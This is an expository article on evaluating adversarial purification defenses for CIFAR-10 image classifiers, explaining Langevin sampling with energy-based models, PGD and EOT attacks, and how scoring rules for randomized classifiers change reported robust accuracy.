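# Adaptive attacks on adversarial purification by long-run Langevin sampling

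## Langevin purification with energy-based models, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial purification is a family of defenses for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier err by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A purifier transforms each image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove such changes. Many purifiers use random sampling. They start from the image and alter it in a series of small, noisy steps that drift toward images to which a generative model assigns high probability.

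The best-known purifier with a long chain comes from Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's *Stochastic Security* (2020; ICLR 2021) and runs 1,500 steps on every image. The paper reported 54.90% accuracy under an attack designed for the defense on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) retrained the model with a smoother activation function, attacked it with exact gradients and measured 6.08% accuracy. Interpreting either figure requires the details of the attack used to measure it.

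### What the attacker may do

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance, but whose label from the classifier differs from the true label of x. For example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a picture by adding a vector too small to see.

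For CIFAR-10, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, meaning the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual perturbation bound is ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker may move each one by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by the full amount, choosing separately whether to raise or lower each one. These small changes can add up inside the network.

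The bound is a narrow convention. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it matches real threats imperfectly. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, and that nobody could refute a claim of robustness without a stated threat model.

Evaluations of purifiers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the weights of every network and the full procedure of the defense. This follows the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public. The random numbers in a randomized defense act somewhat like a key, because the attacker knows their distribution but not the values the defender will draw. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022)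 assumes that the attacker has no access to the state of the random number generator. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a fair secret, since the defender can replace it at will and nobody can extract it through queries. The attacker of a Langevin purifier can therefore run it privately with other noise, as often as the budget allows, but has to find an image on which the defense fails under noise the defender has yet to draw.

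### Projected gradient descent

Finding the worst image within the bound is an optimization problem. Let L(f(x), y) be the classification loss, which is large when the classifier f gives the true label y little probability, and let S be the set of allowed images: all those within ε of the original whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the member of S with the highest loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, starts at a random point in S and repeats

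x(i+1) = Π_S( x(i) + α · sign ∇L(f(x(i)), y) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises for each pixel value. Taking the sign discards the rate, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π_S then clips any value that has left the allowed set. With α = 2/255, four steps in one direction move a value from the original to the edge of the set. Attacks on purifiers typically run for 50 or 100 steps, and the remaining steps adjust each value within the set. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow et al. takes a single step of length ε.

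Because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, a poor gradient still moves many pixels a full step in the wrong direction. This matters a good deal when a random purifier sits between the attacker's image and the classifier.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was that PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at many different places but with nearly the same loss. But their experiments used ordinary networks, where one backward pass gives the exact gradient.

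### Energy and the Langevin step

An energy-based model (EBM) is a network U that takes an image and returns a single number, its energy. It defines a probability density over images,

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−U(x)) over all possible images. Low energy means high probability. Nobody can compute Z for images of any useful size, but sampling does not need it: Z is the same for every x, so the gradient of log p(x) is simply −∇U(x). Training avoids Z as well. Each update lowers the energy of a batch of real images and raises the energy of a batch that the model itself has generated, until the two kinds of image are hard to tell apart by energy.

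To generate an image, or to purify one, Hill and colleagues repeat the Langevin step

x(k+1) = x(k) − (τ²/2) ∇U(x(k)) + τ z(k)

Here x(k) is the image after k steps, and x(0) is the input. The gradient is with respect to the pixels, so the middle term shifts the image toward lower energy. The vector z(k) is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each pixel value. The step size τ scales both terms, and multiplying the gradient by τ²/2 and the noise by τ makes a long chain of small steps approach the distribution p. Without the noise, the image would settle at the nearest energy minimum.

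Hill and colleagues use τ = 0.01, so the noise added in one step has a standard deviation of about a third of ε. Without the energy gradient, the accumulated noise would reach roughly ε after ten steps and about twelve times ε after 1,500, leaving little of the picture. The gradient therefore has to keep pulling the image back toward a natural image throughout the run.

### A purifier of 1,500 steps

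Hill and colleagues train the two networks in their defense separately. The base classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, a common large network for CIFAR-10, trained in the ordinary way. The EBM has fewer than 700,000 weights and is trained without labels or attacked images. To classify an image, Hill and colleagues run 1,500 Langevin steps on it and pass the result to the base classifier. Since the outcome varies with the noise, they run many chains in parallel and average the classifier's outputs.

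Langevin purification was attractive because it works with an unmodified classifier, so it could protect networks already in use. Adversarial training, the most successful defense of the time, trains the classifier on attacked images generated along the way, and many earlier purifiers also needed a classifier retrained on transformed images. The small EBM keeps the running time manageable, with 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images taking about 13 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

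EBMs tend to produce realistic images after a short run of sampling but oversaturated ones if the chain continues. Hill and colleagues prevented this by switching from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent after the first 50,000 of 150,000 training batches. They call the resulting model convergent because its short and long chains produce similar-looking images. When they used Adam throughout, long chains ruined natural accuracy, and therefore robust accuracy as well.

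A chain that converges to p eventually loses all dependence on its starting point, so every trace of the attack must vanish. Hill and colleagues also found that attacked images have marginally higher energy than natural ones, so the drift should lead away from them. But a chain run to convergence would erase the class as well, and a picture of a ship could finish as a frog. The class survives because such chains mix slowly. For a long time the image moves around within one region of low energy and rarely crosses into another, a behaviour known as metastability. If the regions line up with the classes, the ship remains a ship while its fine detail, including the attacker's pattern, is redrawn. Hill and colleagues report that this alignment arises without any adjustment to the classifier. They saw almost no robustness at 100 steps or fewer. More steps increased it until it levelled off near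 2,000, and they settled on 1,500 as a compromise with natural accuracy and computation time.

They also argue from chaos theory that an attacker cannot obtain informative gradients through the Langevin dynamics. They measure how quickly neighbouring images separate under these dynamics (the maximal Lyapunov exponent) and find that the defense operates just inside the chaotic range, where a tiny initial difference grows exponentially.

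This reason is weaker than the loss of memory because it concerns how hard it is for an attacker to find a bad image and leaves open whether bad images exist. Athalye and colleagues call the general pattern obfuscated gradients, and they distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary with random draws, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. A purifier with 1,500 random steps is prone to at least the last two kinds. Defenses that relied on such effects had already fared poorly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and the other in part.

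### The test against attacks on the base classifier

In the first test in *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues ran PGD on the base classifier alone, with ε = 8/255, and then sent the attacked images through the purifier and the classifier together. They did the same for two earlier models, IGEBM and JEM. Du and Mordatch presented IGEBM, an image generator, in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), and also claimed that it could classify images robustly under adversarial attack. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is both a classifier and an energy-based model (EBM). It relies on the observation that one can reinterpret a classifier as a joint EBM of images and labels. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) builds on the same observation.

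| Model | Images | No purification | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | natural | 95.30% | 95.86% | 84.12% |
| Hill and colleagues | attacked | 0.00% | 0.01% | 78.91% |
| IGEBM | natural | 47.14% | 48.85% | 48.7% |
| IGEBM | attacked | 32.19% | 36.74% | 37.5% |
| JEM | natural | 92.82% | 90.93% | 75.5% |
| JEM | attacked | 9.29% | 12.55% | 23.8% |

The 1,500-step figures for IGEBM and JEM come from 1,000 test images.

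The purifier appears to work as the theory predicted. PGD reduces the unpurified classifier's accuracy from 95.30% to zero. Ten Langevin steps barely change this, but 1,500 steps raise accuracy on the same attacked images to 78.91%. Purification lowers accuracy on natural images by about 11 points, and the attack lowers it by only another 5.

Long chains help the older models far less. With IGEBM, the classifier has most of its robustness before purification, but it labels fewer than half of the natural images correctly. With JEM, lengthening the chain from 10 to 1,500 steps raises accuracy on attacked images by about 11 points and lowers it on natural images by about 15. Hill and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since both models produce oversaturated images in long chains, but they did not retrain either model to check.

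The 78.91% is still weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the purifier. PGD searched for changes that increased the loss of f(x), but the defended system is f(T(x)), where T is the 1,500 steps, so the search did not select for changes that would survive T. Hill and colleagues themselves say that such images are "relatively easy to secure", and they use the test mainly to compare energy-based defenses with one another. Carlini and colleagues call resisting an attack that ignores the defense "necessary but not sufficient", and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

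An experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows that an attack designed against the wrong model can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% natural accuracy. Twenty PGD steps on the network itself reduced this to 45.8%, while PGD images made on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. For the Langevin defense, including the purifier in the attack reduced accuracy from 78.91% to the published 54.90%.

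Differentiating through the Langevin chain does not guarantee a strong attack. The original evaluations of IGEBM and JEM did this, but Hill and colleagues found that their own PGD attack on the classifier alone was as strong or much stronger. This should not happen, because the attack through the chain has strictly more information about the defense. Athalye and colleagues list a similar reversal, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, among the symptoms of obfuscated gradients. Hill and colleagues thought that the second-order differentiation a Langevin chain requires might be interfering with the attack.

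### Robust accuracy as an upper limit

The true robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images for which every member of the allowed set gets the right label. Nobody can check every member, because even an attacker restricted to whole brightness steps has up to 17 options for each of 3,072 values, so the number of combinations can have nearly 3,800 digits.

An attack tries only a tiny selection of the allowed perturbations. If one causes an error, the image is not robust. Otherwise, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. Measured robust accuracy counts both kinds of image as robust, so for a deterministic classifier it can be too high but not too low. Croce and colleagues express this in terms of loss, noting that a suboptimal perturbation gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and hence an upper bound on robust accuracy.

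A stronger attack on the same classifier can lower its measured accuracy by a little or a lot. When Mądry and colleagues lengthened their attack from 7 steps to 20, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. On *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, one model had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, reduced that to 18.50%, and the maintainers lowered it to 7.40% by restarting one of the component attacks 30 times instead of once. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine defenses that run an optimization at test time, including purifiers, and concluded that all nine papers had overestimated their robustness. The accuracy of one defense fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

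A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and colleagues note that the available methods often apply only to networks designed for them. Hill and colleagues offer no proof for the Langevin defense, so the evidence for its robustness depends on the strength of the attacks that people have tried.

When the purifier is random, the accuracy measured under attack can fall below the true robust accuracy, so it may not be an upper limit. This can happen if an evaluator counts an attack as successful because one chain led to a wrong label, when the defense would label the image correctly on average. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many chains to average before calling the classifier fooled. The attack must also average over several chains, because the gradient through a single chain depends on that chain's noise. Each additional chain adds 1,500 evaluations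 of the EBM to every attack step.

The evaluator must also choose how to compute gradients in the backward pass. Treating the purifier as the identity in this pass takes little compute but gives only an approximate gradient. Differentiating through all 1,500 steps takes much more compute, and ordinary backpropagation runs out of graphics memory long before it finishes. With either method, the evaluator must still decide how many further attacks, with more steps, more chains or no gradients, have to fail before the measured robustness should be believed.

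## Deciding when a randomized classifier has been fooled

Two runs of a Langevin purifier on the same image can lead to different labels. This hardly matters for most images, but for an image near the boundary between two classes, 19 runs might give "ship" and the twentieth "frog". Whether an attacker has fooled the classifier then depends on how many runs the evaluator makes and how they combine the labels.

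### The averaged classifier

Hill and colleagues remove the ambiguity by defining a classifier with no randomness in it. With f for the base classifier and T(x) for the purified image, as before, the averaged classifier is

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

where the expectation E covers all the noise the purifier might draw. The output of f is a list of logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the classes before converting them to probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest expected logit. Although T is random, F gives each image one fixed label, so the usual definition of an adversarial example applies to it without change.

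Nobody can compute F exactly. An evaluator estimates it by running H independent chains from x, which end at the purified images x̂(1) to x̂(H), and averaging the logits:

F̂_H(x) = (1/H) · [ f(x̂(1)) + … + f(x̂(H)) ]

The random error in this estimate is proportional to 1/√H, so halving it takes four times as many chains. The chains that decide the label are called defense replicates. An attacker separately chooses how many attack replicates to use for computing gradients.

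F labels an image correctly when the true class has a higher expected logit than every other class. An average over finitely many chains can still put a wrong class ahead. Hill and colleagues show this with two images that F labels correctly. They estimated each image's logits many times and plotted those of the true class and the runner-up. For one image the two sets lie far apart, and a few chains are enough to give the right label every time. For the other they overlap, and errors remain likely even when H is large.

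Earlier evaluations usually judged a randomized defense by a single run, or by the 10 to 30 runs the attacker was already using to estimate the gradient. Hill and colleagues consider both checks unsound, because an image like the second one can fail them even without an attack.

### How chance produces false breaks

Suppose an evaluator checks the label after each of 50 attack steps and stops at the first error. Suppose also that the attack is useless and the image stays near the boundary, where each check has a 5% chance of giving the wrong label. All 50 checks give the right label with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. The evaluator therefore has about a 92% chance of recording a false break, which is a recorded success on an image that F labels correctly. Five restarts would bring the number of checks to 250 and make a false break almost certain.

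Averaging more chains in each check quickly lowers the error rate. Suppose the 5% rate applies to an average of 15 chains, and that the gap between the true logit and the runner-up is normally distributed across chains. The 1/√H rule then gives the error rates for other numbers of chains on the same image.

| Chains per check | Wrong label in one check | At least one wrong label in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
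| 1 | 34% | almost 100% |
| 15 | 5% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 6% |
| 150 | 0.00001% | 0.0005% |

However, no number of chains is enough for every image. An image that fails a third of its 15-chain checks still fails about 9% of its 150-chain checks, so running 50 checks with 150 chains each would almost certainly produce at least one false break.

A noisy check can also favor the defender by giving the right label to an image that F gets wrong. But if the attack ends at the first wrong label, repeated checking soon corrects this mistake and never corrects a false break, so the bias makes the defense look weaker than the averaged classifier is.

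### Screening with 15 chains and confirming with 150

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues guard against false breaks by checking each apparent success a second time with more chains. They first classify the natural image with 150 chains, and if the label is wrong they count the image as a failure without attacking it. Otherwise they attack it, running 15 chains at each step to compute the gradient and averaging those same chains to get a provisional label. If the provisional label is wrong, they run 150 chains on the attacked image and declare it broken if this larger average is wrong too. If either label is right, the attack continues from where it was.

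They use two sample sizes only to save computation, and say that ideally the attack and the defense would use the same number of chains. For the borderline image above, 50 attack steps need 750 chains for the gradients. The 15-chain screen would raise two or three false alarms on average, which would take about 375 more chains to recheck. Checking every step with 150 chains would take 7,500 chains.

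The main evidence for the rule comes from borderline images. Hill and colleagues found many borderline images whose label varied from one estimate to the next with about 10 chains but was consistently correct with about 150. They judged 150 chains stable enough for several hundred attack steps. They also varied the number of defense replicates on 1,000 test images and found that 150 gave close to the highest accuracy the defense could reach.

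Some false breaks probably remain. When Hill and colleagues extended the attack well beyond 50 steps, most breaks still came within the first 50, but a few appeared over the next few hundred. They think leftover randomness probably caused some of these late breaks. Such scoring errors would make their published 54.90% slightly too low. Better scoring cannot correct for a weak attack, which would make the figure too high.

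### Saving the attacked images and re-scoring them

In their evaluation framework, MEFA, Du and colleagues completely separate the attack from the final classification. They run the attack for a set number of steps and save the attacked image. A second program then purifies the saved image with as many new chains as the evaluator wants, averages the logits and assigns the label.

Re-scoring is fast because it needs no gradients. For the energy-based defense, it takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. Attacking the 510 test images takes 4.5 days, but an evaluator can later change the number of defense replicates without repeating the attack. Other researchers can also re-score the saved images.

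Du and colleagues use 50 defense replicates, a third as many as *Stochastic Security*, which is reasonable because they check each saved image only once. In the worked example, a single check with 50 chains gives a wrong label about once in 750 times, whereas 50 such checks give at least one wrong label about 6% of the time. To choose the number, Du and colleagues purified each attacked image in ten trials with 1, 20, 50 or 100 chains per trial. They then tested whether the logits of the true class differed clearly from those of the strongest wrong class. The share of images with a clear difference grew with the number of chains, and they chose 50 as a compromise between stability and computation.

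They also measured how much the reported accuracy varies from trial to trial, using a diffusion purifier instead of the energy-based defense. A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model trained to denoise. The table gives robust accuracy in three trials on the same 60 images.

| Trial | 1 chain | 30 chains | 50 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% |
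| 2 | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |
| 3 | 58.33% | 60.00% | 58.33% |
| Mean | 54.44% | 57.78% | 56.67% |
| Standard deviation | 5.36 points | 2.55 points | 1.67 points |

Each of the 60 test images is worth 1.67 points, so the best and worst trials differ by six images with one chain and by two with 50. Three trials give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the spread shrinks with more chains, as theory predicts. More chains don't reduce the error that comes from testing so few images. At an accuracy near 57%, the choice of 60 images alone gives a standard error of about 6 points.

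On a larger test set, random variation between runs mostly cancels out, so even a one-chain score becomes fairly stable. But this score still differs from the averaged classifier's accuracy. An image that the defense labels correctly in 60% of runs adds 0.6 of a correct answer to the expected one-chain score. With 50 chains, that image usually counts as fully correct, while an image labeled correctly in 40% of runs usually counts as fully wrong.

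Averaging can therefore raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on how often borderline images are still classified correctly after the attack. When Du and colleagues used a weak attack on their smooth EBM, treating the purifier as the identity in the backward pass, going from one chain to 50 raised accuracy from 44.14% to 49.80%. Many images had been misclassified in only a minority of runs, and averaging corrected these errors. Under an attack with full gradients, the same change lowered accuracy from 8.43% to 6.08%, because some images had been classified correctly in a single run only by luck.

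### Which attacked image to save

An attack of 100 steps produces 100 candidate images, and the evaluator has to choose one to re-score. Three common choices are the first image that the classifier gets wrong, the last image, and the image with the highest loss.

Stopping at the first error overstates the attack because it selects for errors caused by random noise. In the worked example, 92% of attacks on the borderline image are recorded as successes, but if the evaluator saved the images from those successes and checked each again with 15 new chains, 95% of them would get the right label. The first error also tends to come early. Du and colleagues plotted the loss during an attack on one image and found that it levelled off after about 20 steps, and that the first misclassified image had a much lower loss than the later ones. Re-scoring only that first image would remove the false success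 but test an unfinished attack, which could make the defense look too strong.

Using the attack's last image avoids selecting an image by luck, but the loss fluctuates, so the final step may be poor. Choosing the image with the highest loss protects against this. Each loss is an average over a few random chains, so the highest value is partly luck, but re-scoring the chosen image with new chains keeps that luck from affecting the verdict.

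Du and colleagues save the last image for plain PGD and the image with the highest loss for APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. With 50 defense replicates, both procedures gave 6.08% for the smooth EBM. For the diffusion purifier in the three-trial test, they gave 41.76% and 42.75%. The choice of which image to save therefore seems to matter little once the attack has levelled off, although the two procedures also use different step-size rules.

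### Re-scoring DiffAttack

Du and colleagues also applied their scoring procedure to an existing attack on diffusion purifiers. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) reported robust accuracy of 46.88% for a purifier with a continuous-time diffusion model and 54.69% for one with a discrete-time model (DDPM). They treat the label of an attacked image as random and point out that one error does not show that the probability of a correct label is low, so they keep optimizing an image after the classifier has misclassified it.

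| Purifier | Original report | Re-scored, 1 chain | Re-scored, 50 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time diffusion | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Discrete-time diffusion (DDPM) | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |

The rise from one chain to 50 is the cleaner evidence, because only the number of defense replicates changes. It is about 6 points for the continuous-time model and 3 for the discrete-time model. The larger rise from the original report to the one-chain score is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues attribute it to scoring during the attack, but they also ran DiffAttack on their own selection of images. These figures show only how much the method of deciding when a classifier has been fooled can change the reported strength of one attack. A stronger attack could still push the same purifiers' accuracy well below 46.88%.

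### When the attacker can try again

The averaged classifier is convenient for research, but a deployed system may not compute it. At the speed Hill and colleagues report, running 150 chains for a single image takes about 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so a service that handles many images might classify each from a single run. An attacker who gets a wrong label by luck on that run has succeeded, even if averaging over many runs would have given the correct label.

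In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who sees only the labels and submits the same image repeatedly. If each answer uses new noise and is correct with probability p, then N answers are all correct with probability p^N. For p = 0.95, 14 attempts are more likely than not to produce at least one error. Repetition doesn't help against a classifier with fixed noise, because it gives the same answer every time.

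Lucas and colleagues calculated how the accuracy of randomized smoothing would fall as an attacker made more attempts. This defense adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and split the results into groups, each of which gave one answer. The randomized version was less accurate than a version with a fixed random seed at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies per answer that the original defense used.

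Averaging over more chains also protects against repeated attempts, because it pushes p toward 0 or 1 for most images. With 150 chains, an attacker would need millions of attempts to succeed with the borderline image in the worked example, though images even closer to the boundary remain vulnerable.

Fixing the seed also has a drawback, because an attacker who learns it can target the exact noise the defender will use. When Lucas and colleagues attacked a fixed-seed version of JEM's purifier, its robustness was nearly identical to that of the random version. With DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, robust accuracy was 88% with random noise and 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and alternating between three matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness. The 21-point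 gap could also mean that random noise kept the attack from finding weaknesses, since later attacks have reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy far below 67%. Lucas and colleagues advise avoiding randomness where possible and also testing a deterministic version of any defense that uses it. They did not test the 1,500-step Langevin purifier, whose deterministic version would have to fix the noise at every step.

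In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) compare several criteria for deciding whether an attack has fooled a diffusion purifier. Designers usually intended these purifiers to run once per image. One criterion, from the earlier paper *DiffHammer*, counts an attack as successful if any of N purifications leads to a wrong label. This corresponds to a login system that blocks a user after, say, ten failed attempts. But spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit. Kassis and colleagues conclude that a single-run defense is safe only if the chance of error is negligible, and they recommend a majority vote over several purified copies instead.

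A majority vote approximates the averaged classifier but can give a different label. If the true class leads by one logit in two runs and trails by five in a third, the vote gives the right label and the average gives the wrong one. An evaluator should therefore combine runs the same way the system under test does.

The rule for deciding when the classifier has been fooled can change measured robust accuracy by more than 20 points. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack and full gradients, using ten purifications per check. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when a single error counted as a break and 39.45% under majority vote. Both figures may include false breaks, because the attack checks the image at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success. The lower figure therefore corresponds to an attacker with up to 1,000 live attempts, not ten. To measure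 the threat from ten attempts, an evaluator would save one attacked image and purify it ten more times. According to Kassis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues use a rule of this type, purifying the final image 20 times and counting any error as a break. An image with a 5% chance of error per run would survive that test 36% of the time.

Each verdict answers a different threat:

| How the system answers | What the attacker can do | Verdict to report |
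|---|---|---|
| One run | Submit an image once | Share of correct labels over many new runs |
| One run | Retry up to N times | Correct only if all N new runs are correct |
| One run | Retry without limit | Correct only if the chance of error is negligible |
| Average of H chains | Submit an image once | Label from a new average of H chains |
| Average of H chains | Retry up to N times | Correct only if N new averages are all correct |
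| Fixed noise | Learn the seed and retry | The single fixed label, after an attack on that seed |

Kassis and colleagues reject the average over single runs, the first verdict in the table, because a few fragile images can dominate it. But for an attacker with one attempt against a single-run system, this average estimates exactly the quantity that matters. The averaged classifier with many chains is better for comparing defenses or attacks, because it separates the effect of the attack from random variation between runs.

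Natural accuracy needs to be measured with the same decision rule as robust accuracy, since the purifier's noise causes errors on unattacked images too. With the smooth EBM, a single run classifies 75.88% of natural images correctly, and averaging over 50 chains raises this to 84.51%. Comparing 50-chain natural accuracy with one-chain robust accuracy would therefore attribute some of the purifier's own errors to the attack.

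## Averaging the attack gradient over random chains

An attacker who runs a Langevin purifier once and differentiates the loss learns how to fool the classifier under one sequence of noise. The defender will draw a different sequence, under which the same pixel change may raise the loss, lower it or have no effect. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many chains that start from the same image, so effects peculiar to one chain tend to cancel, leaving those common to most chains.

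### The estimator and its noise

The method rests on an identity that Athalye and colleagues state for a random transformation t:

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

The right side is an average of ordinary gradients, which an attacker can estimate by sampling. Hill and colleagues run H chains from the current attack image, average the logits and differentiate the loss of that average:

g(x) = ∇L( (1/H) · [ f(x̂(1)) + … + f(x̂(H)) ], y )

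PGD then steps along the sign of g(x). Here H is the number of attack replicates.

If the gradient for one pixel value has mean μ and standard deviation s across chains, averaging H independent gradients keeps the mean and shrinks the standard deviation to s/√H, but takes H times as much computation. PGD uses only the sign of the average, so averaging helps if it makes that sign match the sign of μ more often. The table is for normally distributed gradients with μ equal to a tenth of s.

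| Chains | Chance of the right sign | Langevin steps per attack step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1,500 |
| 15 | 65% | 22,500 |
| 30 | 71% | 45,000 |
| 60 | 78% | 90,000 |
| 150 | 89% | 225,000 |

Getting 65% of the signs right is still useful because the attacker changes 3,072 values at once. If the loss responds equally strongly to all of them, such a step raises the loss 30% as much as a step with every sign correct. A step based on a single chain raises it only 8% as much.

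Averaging the gradient over more chains reduces only the random part of its error. It doesn't correct an error that all the chains share, which may arise when the attacker treats the purifier as the identity in the backward pass.

### Averaging outputs or averaging losses

Many evaluations use a slightly different estimator. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, compute the loss of each run separately and average the gradients of those losses:

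(1/H) · [ ∇L(f(x̂(1)), y) + … + ∇L(f(x̂(H)), y) ]

The two gradients can point in quite different directions. Take a problem with two classes and three chains, in which the true class leads by 6, 6 and −3 logits. The average lead is 3, so the averaged classifier is still right. The cross-entropy loss for a lead m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which gives 0.05 for the averaged logits and 1.02 for the average of the three losses. The gradient of the loss on the averaged logits weights all three chains equally. The gradient of the average loss puts more than 99% of its weight on the chain where the attack already succeeds, and almost none on the two chains that keep the average label correct.

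The loss of the averaged output is the better match for a defense that averages logits. The average of the losses suits a defense that answers from one run, since it estimates that run's expected loss. The choice makes little difference when the chains agree closely. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, point out that swapping the loss and the expectation is not exact for cross-entropy, which Athalye and colleagues do not discuss explicitly.

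### The budget of the 2021 attack

On 1,000 test images, Hill and colleagues found that the attack became stronger with more replicates and levelled off at 20 to 30. With the 15 replicates they used, the attack was slightly weaker than at the strongest setting, but they expected their five random restarts to make up for some of the difference. Their longer attack used 20 replicates for 1,000 steps, though most breaks still came within 50 steps.

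For one image, the gradients of the full attack need up to

1,500 steps × 15 chains × 50 attack steps × 5 restarts = 5,625,000 Langevin steps

Each of these steps requires a gradient of the energy network. The attack stops early if it breaks the image, but each 150-chain check of an apparent break adds 225,000 steps. At the speed Hill and colleagues report for purification, 5,625,000 steps take about eight minutes on one consumer graphics card. A single restart over all 10,000 test images would take about 11 days on one card, which roughly matches the 2.5 days on four cards they report for one evaluation of the test set. Using 30 replicates instead of 15 would double the time and reduce the gradient noise by 29%.

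Their plateau applies to an attack that used the identity in the backward pass, so it is weak evidence of how many chains an exact gradient needs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used full gradients to attack DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. With 20 replicates and 200 attack steps, robust accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the replicates gave 45.64%, and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%. Both differences are well within the spread between repeated runs, which is more than one point. Doubling the replicates is a mild test, though, because it leaves 71% of the gradient noise.

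### More chains or more attack steps

An attacker with a fixed budget can average the gradient over many chains at each of a few steps, or take many steps with one chain each. Gao and colleagues compare such attacks by their total number of gradient computations, which is k × m for k steps with m samples each. One restart of the 2021 attack on the Langevin purifier requires 750 gradient computations.

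They began with a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack using 10 steps with 5 samples and one using 50 steps with 1 sample both succeeded every time. They then took published attacks on five defenses and repeated them without EOT, adjusting the number of steps and in some cases the step size.

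| Defense | Published attack (steps × samples) | Success | Without EOT (steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

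The discontinuous activation is deterministic, but the published attack on it averaged gradients over random perturbations. For the first three defenses, using one sample per step worked as well with between 1/10 and 1/150 of the computation. Gao and colleagues conclude that these defenses were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD.

Their explanation is that a long attack already averages over the noise, because it draws a new sample at each step. The step size controls how well this works. With α = 2/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the allowed set in four steps, and clipping discards any movement past it, so the value reflects only the last few gradients. A step a hundred times smaller lets the value accumulate hundreds of gradients.

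Averaging the gradient can help when the defense is more random. Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image, and tried to make the classifier output a label they had chosen. At a noise level of 0.25, PGD without EOT worked well if it ran for long enough. At 0.5, 100 steps with 10 samples per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with 1 sample per step.

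Other experiments fit this pattern. EOT was no stronger than plain PGD in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond ten samples. Diffusion purifiers are much more random. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked four of them with 20 steps of PGD. Increasing the samples per step from one to ten lowered every robust accuracy by 12 to 13 points, with DiffPure falling from 69.04% to 55.96%. However, the ten-sample attack used ten times as much compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether the one-sample attack would have done equally well with ten times as many steps.

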